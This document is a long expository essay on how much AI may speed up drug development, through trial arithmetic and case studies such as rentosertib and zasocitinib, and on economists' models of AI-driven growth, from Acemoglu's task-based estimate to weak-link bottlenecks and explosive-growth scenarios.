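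Halving the length of trials saves slightly more time than a tenfold speed-up in discovery. If AI only finds candidates faster, without making them better, it brings the same few successes a bit sooner. It could also supply ten times as many candidates, but somebody would have to pay for ten times as many trials. The venture capital firm a16z notes in *Uneven Frontiers* that the number of drug candidates has roughly doubled while approvals have stayed at around 50 a year. Some of that gap is delay, since a drug that entered trials recently can't have finished them, but the figures are consistent with the idea that more candidates alone don't lead to more approvals.

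The result depends mostly on whether AI produces better candidates or only more of them. It also assumes that companies can pay for more phase 3 trials, which are the largest. If phase 2 success doubles, 30 of the original 100 drugs reach phase 3 instead of 15. A company that can afford only 15 phase 3 trials still ends up with 8.1 approved drugs. It spends less on the early phases because it needs only 50 candidates instead of 100, but patients get no more medicines than before.

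### What happened with rentosertib

Insilico Medicine, a Hong Kong-listed company, developed rentosertib for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Patients live three to four years on average after diagnosis, according to PUMCH's *New Hope for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis*, and existing drugs only slow the decline. Insilico's software identified a protein called TNIK as a target, and generative AI then designed a molecule to block it. The company had a drug candidate in 18 months. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development* puts the out-of-pocket cost at about $150,000, but warns that both the timeline and the cost are the industry's own figures.

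The phase 2a trial, a first small test in patients, was randomised and double-blind, so neither patients nor doctors knew who was taking the drug. Springer Nature Communities' *AI Meets IPF*, the developers' own account, says that 22 Chinese sites enrolled all the patients within nine months, starting in June 2023. The 71 patients took either a placebo (17 people) or one of three doses (18 people each) for 12 weeks. The doctors mainly tested whether the drug was safe, but they also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a full breath.

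AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* reports that lung capacity rose by an average of 98.4 ml (95% confidence interval 10.9 to 185.9) in the group on the highest dose, 60 mg once a day. In the placebo group it fell by 20.3 ml (from a loss of 116.1 to a gain of 75.6). A rise is striking in a disease that normally only gets worse, but the intervals overlap a good deal. A rough calculation from them puts the difference between the groups at 119 ml, with a range from just below zero to almost 250. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development* wrongly calls the 98.4 ml a significant improvement over placebo, when the figure compares patients with their own starting point.

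Safety at that dose also needs monitoring. Seven of the 18 patients had serious adverse events, against three of 17 on placebo. With so few people, the difference could easily be due to chance, but liver toxicity was among the most common reasons for stopping treatment. The developers describe the safety profile as manageable and say the problems went away when patients stopped taking the drug. About half the patients were also on standard medicines, so the groups for judging how rentosertib works alone are very small. All the patients in the trial lived in China. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* describes a similar American trial for 60 people.

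Insilico began phase 3 in 2026. The company will treat 320 patients at 47 Chinese sites for 52 weeks each and expects to finish at the end of 2029, according to City News Service's *AI Drug Discovery Has Found Buyers. Now Comes the Hard Part* (2026). On that schedule, the period from the first patient in phase 2a to the end of phase 3 would take about six and a half years, more than four times as long as finding the molecule did. Insilico says the industry normally needs two and a half to four years to reach a candidate. AI may therefore have shortened patients' wait by one to two and a half years, which is useful but far less than a tenfold speed-up of the whole process.

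### Do AI-designed drugs succeed more often?

In 2024, Jayatunga and colleagues analysed drugs from AI-focused biotechs. They found that 80 to 90% passed phase 1, well above the usual rate, according to City News Service. In phase 2, 40% passed, which they judged comparable to other drugs. PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* gives a more hopeful phase 2 comparison, 45% against 29% for the whole industry, but both analyses use limited data.

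Small samples make such gaps hard to interpret. If the 45% came from 20 drugs, for example, nine succeeded when about six would be expected at the industry rate, and luck alone would produce nine or more about one time in ten. Researchers would need around 80 drugs to have a good chance of telling a true rate of 45% from one of 30%. AI companies may also choose easier diseases or better-understood targets than other firms, which would make the comparison misleading at any sample size.

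It makes sense that AI would help more in phase 1, because software can screen out molecules that are likely to be toxic or poorly absorbed. Deep Phenotype's *Sources & Evidence* separates several reasons a drug can fail later: the target may have little to do with the disease, the molecule may not reach the target at a tolerable dose, or the trial may be badly designed. Better chemistry helps with the molecule but not with a wrong target. Michael Levitt, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, told an audience in Shanghai that scientists have good computer models for atoms and proteins "but we don't have good computer models for patients".

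With the round numbers above, raising the phase 1 pass rate to 85% would increase approvals from 8.1 to 13.8 per 100, but only if the additional drugs that passed did as well in phase 2 as the rest. If those drugs were going to fail anyway, the company would pay for a larger trial before finding out.

The best late-stage results so far are for zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis, which Takeda bought from Nimbus Therapeutics for $4 billion. In two trials, 61% and 52% of patients on zasocitinib saw their psoriasis score improve by at least 90% after 16 weeks, compared with 4 to 5% on placebo and about 16% on an older pill, Otezla, according to Fierce Biotech's *Takeda clears path to FDA with phase 3 data* (2026). BioSpace's *Takeda’s AI-designed pill bests BMS’ Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial* reports that in a later trial, more than 35% of patients on zasocitinib had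 completely clear skin, over 2.5 times the rate on Bristol Myers Squibb's rival pill Sotyktu. Takeda expects the FDA's decision in early 2027.

Zasocitinib is good evidence that computers can help design an excellent molecule, but weaker evidence that AI can find new biology, because Sotyktu already acts on the same protein. It is also disputed whether zasocitinib counts as "AI-discovered", since Nimbus combined machine learning with physics-based simulations and there is no agreed test for the term. Results for two rival pills are in the same range. As of October 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI, no drug that AI discovered or designed had full FDA approval.

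Other candidates have done worse. Bilodeau (2026) reports in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* that Verge Genomics used AI to identify a drug for amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement, but the drug never got beyond an early trial. About a third of the patients stopped after the first dose. The company, now called Verge Labs, later ran a new AI model on their blood samples. When it launched the model, Verge Labs (2026) estimated that the model could have screened out 34% of such patients before the trial, though this is the company's own claim about its own old data. Recursion (2026) scheduled further phase 2 results in November for a drug against an inherited condition that fills the bowel with polyps.

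*AI is not yet driving drug development* (Primack and Rychlewski, 2026) reports that reviewers writing in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery* that year called AI's clinical impact "disappointingly limited". Insilico's co-chief executive, Ren Feng, concedes that AI-developed drugs have not yet shown a higher success rate, and says the main reason is that too few have finished late-stage trials. Both statements are fair, because the evidence so far rules out a dramatic effect on medicine but not yet a moderate improvement in phase 2, which the arithmetic suggests would matter a lot.

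### Faster trials and more human data

Teslo uses osteoporosis, a disease that weakens bones, to show why better drug candidates may not be enough. Researchers have an unusually reliable rat model for it, which is why about 84% of phase 3 trials succeed. Even so, companies have lost interest because the trials are too expensive, and only two candidates remain in late-stage development. Fractures are rare and unpredictable, so a trial has to follow 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years, and it costs $500 million to $1 billion.

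One of her remedies is to use more surrogate endpoints, measurements such as bone density that predict how patients will fare, so that doctors needn't wait for fractures to occur. The FDA accepts short-term surrogates in about 92% of approvals for blood cancers, against roughly half for solid tumours. Her Asimov Press essay cites a 2015 study in which blood cancers attracted 112% more private research money. By the study's estimate, reaching the market one year sooner raises investment by 7 to 23%. Other differences between the cancers might explain part of this, but it is hard to doubt that a shorter path to market increases investment.

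Surrogates can mislead, though. Novartis's drug pelacarsen lowers lipoprotein(a), a particle that carries cholesterol in the blood. In September 2026 the company announced that the drug had not reduced major heart attacks or strokes in patients with a genetic risk, KSL reports. If regulators had accepted the blood test as proof of benefit, doctors might now be prescribing the drug to prevent heart attacks and strokes that it doesn't prevent. A surrogate therefore needs its own evidence, usually from several completed trials. Advocates took 12 years to get bone density through that process, and Teslo blames scattered company data, weak funding and an opaque procedure more than any gap in the science. No single company has much reason to pay to validate a surrogate, because every company can use it afterwards.

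She also wants many more small, early trials. Large phase 3 trials mainly confirm whether a drug works, whereas researchers can learn from early ones how a drug and a disease behave in the human body. More early trials would also supply human data, which most drug-designing AI is short of. In Australia, most early trials can begin once an ethics committee approves them and the regulator is notified. The United States normally requires an application to the FDA as well as an ethics review. Teslo reports that Australian sites start about twice as fast, but the figure comes from informal interviews with industry leaders. She would keep the FDA's power to inspect and halt trials, as well as stricter rules for risky treatments such as new gene therapies.

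Jacob Trefethen and Saloni Dattani present the podcast *Hard Drugs* for the magazine *Works in Progress* and the funder Open Philanthropy. In *Artificial intelligence is transforming how we discover and develop new medicines*, they follow medicines from discovery through testing and manufacturing to delivery, and look for the places where biology, data or economics would hold AI back. Investors stress similar limits. Robert Nelsen of Arch Venture Partners told Primack and Rychlewski that the industry needs regulatory reform and more data on cells and populations. Bijan Salehizadeh of NaviMed Capital expects AI to help with paperwork and statistics, but not with the hard part of opening hundreds of trial sites and enrolling patients at each.

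### If AI speeds up the trials too

An optimist can answer that all of this treats trials as fixed, when AI might improve them as well. A statistical argument supports Amodei's view that trials are slow partly because most drugs barely work. The number of patients needed to detect an effect falls with the square of its size:

*n ∝ 1/δ²,*

where *δ* is the difference between the drug and the comparison. A drug that works twice as well needs a quarter of the patients. Zasocitinib's advantage over placebo was so large that fewer than 20 people in each group would have been enough to show it.

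Takeda nevertheless gathered data on nearly 3,000 people. It also had to compare the pill with Otezla and look for side effects, and a strong benefit doesn't make rare harms easier to find. If a drug seriously injures one person in 1,000, doctors need to treat about 3,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. Patients with a fatal disease may reasonably accept more uncertainty than that, but people probably shouldn't accept it for a skin disease drug or an anti-ageing pill that healthy people would take for decades.

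AI could also predict which trials will fail, so that companies never start them. BioinvestGPT, a Copenhagen start-up, simulates trials on virtual patients. In July 2026 it gave Reuters its forecasts for several large trials before the results were known. It has been right on five of six so far, including the failure of a Novartis muscular dystrophy drug that investors had expected to succeed. It was wrong about the trial of pelacarsen. Forecasts made in advance are much better evidence than a model's fit to old data, but someone tossing a coin would get at least five out of six right about 11% of the time.

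AI might also shorten the trials themselves. Axios' *AI brings savings to clinical trials* (2026) describes a Tufts University analysis that found AI tools could take months off recruiting patients, monitoring them and interpreting data. Those savings would help, but they would not reduce a ten-year process to one year.

Regulators have started to adapt. In December 2025, the FDA qualified its first AI tool for use in drug trials, software that helps pathologists score liver biopsies (Singh, 2026, *AI in drug discovery*). AI might eventually help regulators assess applications too, which would be useful if the number of drug candidates keeps growing. But *AI in Medicine* (Petrie-Flom Center, 2026) predicts that companies will press for shorter or smaller trials, and sometimes for permission to skip traditional trials altogether. If regulators give in, medicines will be approved sooner, but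 it will become clear which ones work only after patients have started taking them.

The optimist's case would be much stronger if AI-designed drugs passed phase 2 more often than other drugs against similar targets, over dozens of candidates. The same is true if a model's forecasts for 50 or 100 trials, published in advance, beat both specialists and the stock market, or if the average time from phase 1 to approval started to fall, after years of rising, without more drugs later being withdrawn. Levitt says he "would not be surprised" if phase 3 became predictable within five years. Predictions could be tested sooner, because enough trials finish each year to score any company willing to publish them.

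### When a cure exists and patients can't get it

A drug approved in the United States or Japan does not automatically become available in Malawi. The company normally has to apply separately to other regulators, and it has little reason to hurry where few people can pay. Takeda forecasts peak sales of $3 billion to $6 billion a year for zasocitinib, and a patent allows a company to set prices with rich buyers in mind. Commercial incentives also affect which drugs are developed. Investors who avoid osteoporosis drugs because the trials are too expensive are unlikely to fund drugs for a parasitic disease whose patients live on a few dollars a day.

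HIV is the best-known example of the delay. Effective drug combinations reached patients in rich countries in the mid-1990s. Most Africans with HIV had to wait until the 2000s, when generic manufacturers had cut the price and donors had begun to pay for treatment. Millions died in the meantime, although the research behind the drugs was already done.

As with the trials, the success rates of the steps in delivery multiply. A drug that cures 95% of the patients who complete the course would cure only about 23% of people with the disease in a country where doctors diagnose 60% of cases, half of those patients can get the drug, and 80% of those who get it complete the course. A perfect drug would raise that to 24%, whereas making the existing one available to every diagnosed patient would double it to 46%. AI might help with diagnosis or lower the cost of manufacturing, but somebody still has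 to pay for the drug, and a health worker has to be there to give it.

Where a treatment can be used also depends on its type. A cheap daily pill that needs no refrigeration can be distributed almost anywhere. Moderna and Merck's melanoma vaccine, which succeeded in a phase 3 trial in 2026, relies on AI to choose the tumour targets for each patient. To offer it, a hospital must be able to remove and analyse a tumour, which many of the world's hospitals can't reliably do. It must also be able to order a vaccine made for one person and give it alongside another expensive cancer drug.

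## Economic growth: how much richer AI could make the world

Lack of money is much of the reason poor patients don't get existing medicines, so AI's benefits depend partly on how much richer it makes the world. Economists' estimates range from a gain of less than 1% in ten years to growth so fast that incomes would double every few years. Most of these economists use closely related models, but they disagree about how much work AI will take over, how much the remaining human work will hold back the rest of the economy, and whether AI will speed up invention as well as production.

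An economy can produce more when people work longer, firms install more machines, or the same people and machines get more done. Economists measure the last of these as total factor productivity (TFP), output per unit of labour and capital combined. TFP in American private business grew by 1.2% a year from 1950 to 2023 (Jones and Tonetti, 2026, *Past Automation and Future A.I*). Overall US growth has stayed near 2% a year for 150 years (Jones, 2026, *AI and Our Economic Future*), a rate that doubles income in 35 years. Explosive growth usually means 30% a year or more, which would double income in less than three years.

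### Acemoglu's sum and a reply

The best-known low estimate comes from *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025), which first circulated in 2024. Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, uses a version of Hulten's theorem. If a task makes up 1% of the economy's costs and becomes 10% cheaper, total costs fall by 0.1%. The rise in total factor productivity (TFP) is the sum of these savings across all the tasks AI affects.

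Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, break his calculation into four factors and then repeat it with inputs of their own.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's tasks that AI could speed up | 19.9% | 60% |
| Share of those where using AI will pay within ten years | 23% | 50% |
| Labour cost saved on each | 27% | 40% |
| Labour's share of the cost of such tasks | 57% | 57% |
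| **Rise in TFP over ten years (the product)** | **0.7%** | **6.8%** |

Acemoglu's first two factors together mean that AI will affect only 4.6% of tasks within a decade. *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (Cunningham, 2025) also lists this figure. Acemoglu's result is about 0.07 percentage points of extra TFP growth a year. GDP would rise somewhat more, because firms would also install more equipment. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* gives his estimate of the GDP gain as 1.1 to 1.6% over ten years.

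Aghion and Bunel arrive at 0.68 points a year, almost ten times as much. The largest difference is in the first row, where their figure is three times Acemoglu's. Acemoglu's source measures whether language models could significantly cut the time a task takes. Theirs compares AI with the abilities that jobs require, which is a much broader measure. Their source also counts tasks without weighting them by value, and Aghion and Bunel assume that weighting would make little difference.

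Their second change is easier to defend. The 23% comes from a study of computer vision at current prices, so using it for a whole decade assumes that AI won't get cheaper in that time. Computing costs have been falling by about 22% a year, and at that pace roughly half the suitable tasks would be worth automating after ten years. If costs fell by 50% a year, the share would be about 80%.

For the third row, Aghion and Bunel average the gains in three studies: about 25% for customer service staff, 40% for analysts and 56% for programmers. Acemoglu leaves out the programmers because the task in that study was too narrow. The average also needs to be converted from output per hour to labour cost. If a worker produces 40% more per hour, the labour cost of each item falls by only 29%, which lowers the final estimate to about 0.49 points. The calculation is easy to follow but very sensitive to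 its inputs. Using the lowest and highest values they consider reasonable, Aghion and Bunel get anything from 0.07 to 1.24 points.

Aghion and Bunel check this against earlier technologies. Productivity growth in Europe rose from 1.8% a year before the First World War to 3.1% in the 1920s, when factories were reorganising around electricity. In the United States it rose from 1.4% to 2.2% in the decade after 1995, when firms adopted digital technology. If AI has a similar effect, it will add between 0.8 and 1.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth. This comparison attributes each speed-up entirely to the technology, although other things changed in those years too. Both speed-ups ended, and Aghion and Bunel expect the one from AI to end once every firm that can use AI has adopted it.

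Electricity took about thirty years to raise productivity. Early electrified factories kept the layout of water mills, with the machines lined up along one central shaft. Managers could arrange the floor around the work only once each machine had its own small motor. AI may need a similar reorganisation, which nobody can predict from a list of tasks.

Later estimates have mostly stayed in the same range. Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025) put the main published predictions between 0.1 and about 1 point of extra labour productivity growth a year. Jonathan Haskel of Imperial College London bases his estimate on investment trends in software, research and data rather than a count of tasks. According to the abstract of his talk for the Canadian institute MS2Discovery, he expects AI to add as much as 1 point a year in the United States and about 0.3 in Europe. An extra point a year adds up,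 since an economy growing at 3% is 34% larger after ten years, compared with 22% at 2% growth.

### Weak links

Hulten's theorem is accurate for small savings, but it can't show what happens if machines do half of all work for almost nothing, because people would then spend their money very differently. To estimate the effect of such a large change, economists need the elasticity of substitution, *s*, which measures how readily one task can replace another. If *s* is 0.5 and one task becomes 10% cheaper relative to another, firms use only about 5% more of it, so they spend a smaller share of their budget on it. When *s* is below 1, the scarce tasks, which economists call weak links, limit output.

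If a driver covers half of a road trip instantly and the other half at her old speed, her average speed only doubles, because the slow half takes as long as before. An economy in which *s* is 0.5 behaves the same way, with tasks in place of stretches of road.

The general formula takes a few steps. Suppose that labour is the only input, and that each task accounts for an equal share of the cost. If *y* is the amount done of each task, total output is

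*Y = [average of y^((s−1)/s)]^(s/(s−1)).*

With *s* below 1, the power (s−1)/s is negative. When machines make a share *a* of the tasks free, *y* becomes infinite for those tasks, so their terms in the average shrink to zero. If the workers who used to do them simply go home, output is multiplied by

*(1 − a)^(−s/(1−s)).*

But those workers can move to the tasks that machines can't do. Each remaining task then gets 1/(1 − a) times as much labour, and output rises by that factor as well. Multiplying the two gives

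*(1 − a)^(−1/(1−s)).*

The same formula holds if some tasks cost more than others, as long as *a* is the share of total cost that becomes free.

| Share of costs that becomes free | Elasticity *s* | Output if workers don't move | Output if workers move freely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.5 | 1.02 times | 1.04 times |
| 33% | 0.3 | 1.19 times | 1.78 times |
| 50% | 0.5 | 2 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 0.5 | 10 times | 100 times |
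| 95% | 0.5 | 20 times | 400 times |
| 95% | 0.3 | 3.6 times | 72 times |

Jones and Tonetti calculate two of these cases, keeping the inputs to all other tasks fixed. Software makes up about 2% of the American economy. If AI wrote unlimited software for free, GDP would rise by about 2% at an elasticity of 0.5, and by less than 1% at 0.3, the value they prefer. They then imagine infinitely productive AI in half of all paid work, a third of the economy. Such a technology would replace every accountant, lawyer and programmer, yet they find a GDP gain of only 18% (the formula gives closer to 19%).

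The last column shows that if workers could all move into the jobs that remain, the gain would be 78% instead of 19%. Accountants can't become electricians overnight, and some never will, so the actual gain probably lies between the two columns and moves towards the higher one over time. The labour-only formula also leaves out land, energy and equipment, which may run short even when workers do not.

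The final tasks to be automated matter most. At an elasticity of 0.5, raising the share of tasks automated from 90% to 95% multiplies output by four, as much as automating the first 50% did. Weak links therefore keep the gains from partial automation small but make the gains from nearly complete automation enormous.

These are increases in the level of output, so the growth rate depends on how long they take. A fourfold increase works out to 7.2% a year over 20 years, or 2.8% a year over 50.

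### How automation can continue without growth speeding up

In a 2019 paper on AI and growth, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones built the model behind much of this debate. As Jones and Tonetti summarise it, machines gradually take over tasks in the production of goods and ideas, while bottlenecks limit the effect. Growth can explode if AI fully automates both kinds of production.

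The formula above shows why automation need not speed up growth before then. Suppose that machines take over a fixed fraction *x* of the remaining human tasks every year, and do them so cheaply that only human work limits output. The human share, 1 − a, then shrinks at the rate *x*, and output grows at

*x/(1 − s).*

If machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year and *s* is 0.5, the economy grows by 2% a year. Growth could stay at that rate for centuries while people do fewer and fewer tasks. For growth to accelerate, *x*, the share of remaining tasks that machines take over each year, has to rise.

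As automation spreads, machine-made things become so cheap that they take up little of anyone's budget, and more spending goes to work that still needs people. Jones and Tonetti give the examples of running a kindergarten class and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. Economists call this shift in spending the Baumol cost disease, after William Baumol. If 5% of tasks always needed people, growth would eventually fall to the rate at which people get better at those tasks.

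### How tight are the bottlenecks?

The gain in output depends heavily on *s*, the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If workers can move freely to the remaining tasks, making half of all tasks free multiplies output by 2.7 when *s* is 0.3 and by 10 when it is 0.7. If *s* were 1 or more, making even one task free would make output infinite, which is a good reason to think *s* is below 1.

Jones and Tonetti cite a review of many studies with an average of 0.3, and newer studies with values from 0.4 to 0.7. All of these measure how easily capital replaces labour in general, which should be somewhat easier than replacing one task with another because firms can also switch a task from people to machines. The studies therefore support a value of *s* well below 1, though they are based on past machines.

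Computers provide a second test. A chip now holds 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. If computing could easily replace everything else, its share of income should have risen sharply. In American private business, the share that goes to information technology rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0%. That is what an elasticity below 1 predicts. Jones explains in the working-paper version of his essay that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. An optimist can reply that advanced AI would make that decision too, so the limits of earlier computers are weak evidence of the limits of AI.

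Jones and Tonetti also look at where past growth came from. They estimate that machines improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks each performed. If firms in 1950 had stopped giving machines new tasks, but the machines had kept improving, 87% of later growth in total factor productivity would not have happened.

An unusual weakness of this estimate is that it relies on ChatGPT's research tool to determine which tasks firms had automated and when. The two economists asked the tool to list the tasks in each industry and rate them year by year. They call this measurement heroic, and they calculate that if ChatGPT overstated the pace of automation by a factor of two, the machines' advantage in private business falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. The broad history is convincing, but the numbers they use in their forecasts are much less certain.

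### Two simulated futures

Jones and Tonetti use these estimates to simulate the coming decades. In their model, automation produces more ideas, and those ideas make further automation possible, so growth accelerates even without a sudden breakthrough.

In the first simulation, AI continues the historical pattern of private business. Growth rises from 2.0% to only about 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would have been without the acceleration. In the second, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060. Infinite income is impossible in a real economy, and it means that growth has become too fast for the model to describe, because the model has no limits on energy or materials. If people must always do even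 3% of the tasks, income never becomes infinite and growth eventually slows.

The second simulation is more a thought experiment than a forecast. It starts in 2020 with growth at about twice the actual rate, so the world has already fallen behind it. The first simulation may be too cautious, because it assumes that AI will automate work no faster than tractors, typewriters and databases did. Jones and Tonetti treat the two as extremes and expect something in between.

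The figures have also changed between versions of the paper, which is still marked preliminary. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) quotes 13% growth by 2040 in the fast case and objects that even this is too slow. It predicts at least 30% by then, mainly on the grounds that automation will come sooner than Jones is willing to consider. The Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), by contrast, treats Jones's essay as a reason to expect little change in the medium term, even if AI keeps improving rapidly.

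### When AI also produces ideas

New ideas are what keep rich economies growing, so AI that does research could matter more than AI that does office work. Economists often write the growth of technology, *A*, as

*dA/dt = δ × R^λ × A^(1−β),*

where *R* is the amount of research and δ is a constant. The number λ (lambda) is usually between 0 and 1. It is below 1 when researchers duplicate each other's work, so that twice as much research produces less than twice as much progress. The number β (beta) measures how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances. Dividing by *A* gives the growth rate of technology:

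*g = δ × R^λ × A^(−β).*

As long as people do the research, *R* grows slowly, roughly with the population, and has to keep growing just to prevent a slowdown. Now suppose that AI does all the research, and that better technology supplies proportionally more of it. Then *R* grows in step with *A*, and

*g is proportional to A^(λ−β).*

Growth speeds up only if λ is larger than β. If λ is 0.8 and β is 0.5, each doubling of technology raises the growth rate by 23%. If β is 1 instead, each doubling lowers it by 13%. So automating research doesn't guarantee explosive growth, because growth also depends on how quickly good ideas run out.

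Even a successful loop can take a long time. In this equation, technology becomes infinite after 1/[(λ − β) × g₀] years, where *g₀* is the initial growth rate. If growth starts at 2% a year and λ exceeds β by 0.5, this takes 100 years.

For the economy as a whole, Jones and Tonetti take λ = 1 and β = 3 from a 2020 study of research productivity. With those values, each doubling of technology in the simple loop would cut the growth rate to a quarter. Growth can still accelerate if a 1% improvement in technology raises research input by more than 3%. Their model allows for this because better ideas improve the machines, machines take over more tasks, and the larger economy pays for more machines and more research.

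The paper combines these effects into a single number, Φ (phi). Growth explodes if Φ is above 1. Φ is 2.06 when the whole economy resembles the computer industry and 0.95 when it resembles private business. The second figure is too close to 1 to settle whether growth would explode. It uses a long-run capital share of 36%, but the paper's formula and printed parameters give 41%, which would raise Φ to about 1.13. One of the printed values may be an error. Either way, growth would probably change slowly for decades. With Φ at 0.95, growth should eventually reach 19% a year, but it is still only 2.5% in 2075.

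### Can AI research feed itself?

AI research may be easier to speed up than research in general. Developers can immediately copy an AI system that is better at research, and they can improve software without waiting for slow biological experiments, such as studies of ageing in mice. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) argues that AI is on track to automate most AI research within a few years, and that preliminary evidence suggests progress could then accelerate sharply.

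In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), Karthik Tadepalli, an economist at the research organisation GovAI, tests whether software improvements alone could sustain such an acceleration. Tadepalli holds the number of human researchers and the amount of computing hardware fixed. AI can then improve in two ways. It can become more efficient, so that the same chips do more research, or more capable, so that it can do a larger share of research tasks.

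He finds that efficiency and capability both have to improve quickly. If only efficiency improves, the weak-link ceiling limits research to *(1 − a)^(−1/(1−s))* times what the human researchers would produce alone, however much work the AI does. If only capability improves, the ceiling rises, but a fixed stock of chips has to cover more tasks. Older models left this out because they treated research as one interchangeable quantity. In such a model, enough first-year computer science students could replace Alec Radford, who led the development of the first GPT models.

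Tadepalli measures each kind of progress by how many times it doubles when total past research effort doubles. A value above 1 supports an explosion. Using the length of tasks AI systems can complete, he estimates 3.45 for capability, with a 95% range from 0.60 to 8.22. For efficiency, he estimates 1.07, with a range from 0.45 to 2.52. Both conditions hold in 49% of random draws from these ranges and those of his other inputs.

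That 49% is better read as "we don't know" than as a forecast. The rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the uncertainty, and existing estimates of it differ tenfold. An explosion never happens in the fifth of his draws with the slowest efficiency progress, but happens in 85% of the fastest fifth. He also leaves out the computing power needed to train new models and run experiments, which could delay progress even if AI took over all the thinking.

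AI progress can accelerate more easily when hardware limits it less. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* gives the software loop about a 50% chance of sustaining acceleration by itself. Its estimate is about 65% if AI only improves chip technology, and about 80% if AI only expands chip production. These figures are the researchers' judgements, and they concern AI progress rather than the growth of the whole economy.

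### Models in which growth explodes

In a review of the economic theory of transformative AI, Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating production alone would raise growth dramatically, while automating research alone might not. This is because production has always needed human workers, whose numbers grow slowly. If robots can build robots, the workforce can grow as fast as factories can make them.

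In the simplest version, all output comes from machines. If *B* is the value of what a machine produces in a year divided by its cost, annual growth equals the share of output reinvested times *B*, minus the share of machines that wears out each year. If a fifth of output is reinvested, *B* is 0.4 and 5% of machines wear out, growth is only 3%. If the machines became four times as productive, it would be 27%. Full automation therefore produces very fast growth only if machines also produce enough to cover their cost within a year or so. But if better technology keeps raising *B*, growth will keep accelerating.

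*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models how progress in one industry can speed up research in others. In one feedback loop, better technology improves research directly. Better software, for example, can help engineers design better chips, which then run more AI researchers. In a second loop, a richer economy can pay for more research. Growth explodes if the two loops together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automated software research and 5% automation elsewhere lead to a singularity, where output becomes infinite, within six years.

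Explosive growth is the most dramatic result in the literature, but it assumes the complete automation of software research, which hasn't happened. The result holds despite bottlenecks only if the automation of tasks continues fast enough. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson and colleagues trace the idea to the mathematician Irving J. Good, who wrote in the 1960s that an ultra-intelligent machine could design even better machines. They add a way to calculate how strong this feedback would have to be to produce explosive growth.

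The research institute Epoch AI published a larger model called GATE in 2025. In GATE, investment buys chips and research on algorithms, which together determine AI's effective computing power. More effective computing power automates more tasks, which raises output and pays for further investment. Users can change how much computing power full automation requires, how easily tasks can substitute for one another, and how much it costs to build factories quickly. Jones and Tonetti list Epoch AI's work among the studies in which explosive growth is possible. GATE's weakest step is the one from computing power to automated tasks, because nobody knows how much computing power it would take to automate the last few per cent of human work, and those last few per cent have the largest effect.

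Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who later worked on GATE, took a broader approach in 2023. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), they examined 12 arguments for and against explosive growth caused by AI and gave it even odds of happening by the end of the century, though with high uncertainty.

### What would settle the disagreement

Acemoglu and Davidson are answering somewhat different questions. Acemoglu estimates how much money firms will save over ten years by using AI on some existing tasks. Davidson and colleagues ask what happens after AI takes over the research that produces AI. Both could be right if Acemoglu describes the 2020s and Davidson a later decade. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, likewise traces the range of growth estimates to assumptions about which tasks AI can do, how those tasks fit together, how fast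 firms adopt AI and whether it produces ideas.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes the remaining disagreement largely to weak links. Economists see bottlenecks as serious constraints because bottlenecks have limited every earlier technology. AI optimists expect systems that can do nearly all the bottleneck tasks too. Economists have better evidence about how economies behave while some of those tasks still need people, but little evidence about how soon AI will be able to do them. The optimists are often closer to the data on that.

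The rate at which AI takes over the remaining human work, weighted by cost, would be especially informative. In Jones and Tonetti's slow scenario, AI initially takes over 1.7% of the remaining tasks a year, and in their fast one, 4%. At an elasticity of 0.3, those rates would contribute about 2.4% and 5.7% a year to growth. Researchers could track the rate by finding out each year which tasks firms hand over completely, because a task is still partly human work if a person has to check every result.

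Spending on AI could show how much bottlenecks limit growth. If AI's price keeps falling while its share of total income rises for many years, AI is probably replacing other inputs more easily than computers did. If the share rises during a building boom and then falls, as it did for computers after 2000, bottlenecks are probably still limiting growth. A few years of heavy investment would be consistent with either case.

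The crucial measurement for the research loop is how much efficiency improves when laboratories add AI researchers but not chips. Developers have this data and could publish it. For production, engineers could measure how long a robot factory takes to produce enough to pay for another one, and how many people it needs during that time.

GDP data will be slow to show how much AI is raising growth. An extra 0.07 percentage points a year would be too small to distinguish from normal fluctuations in productivity statistics. Aghion and Bunel's estimate of 0.68 points would raise TFP growth from its long-run 1.2% to nearly 1.9%, which should be visible after several years. In Jones and Tonetti's slow simulation, a future of explosive growth and one of permanent bottlenecks look the same for 75 years. In their fast simulation, growth exceeds 6% by 2030.

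## From output to welfare: who gains and what it is worth

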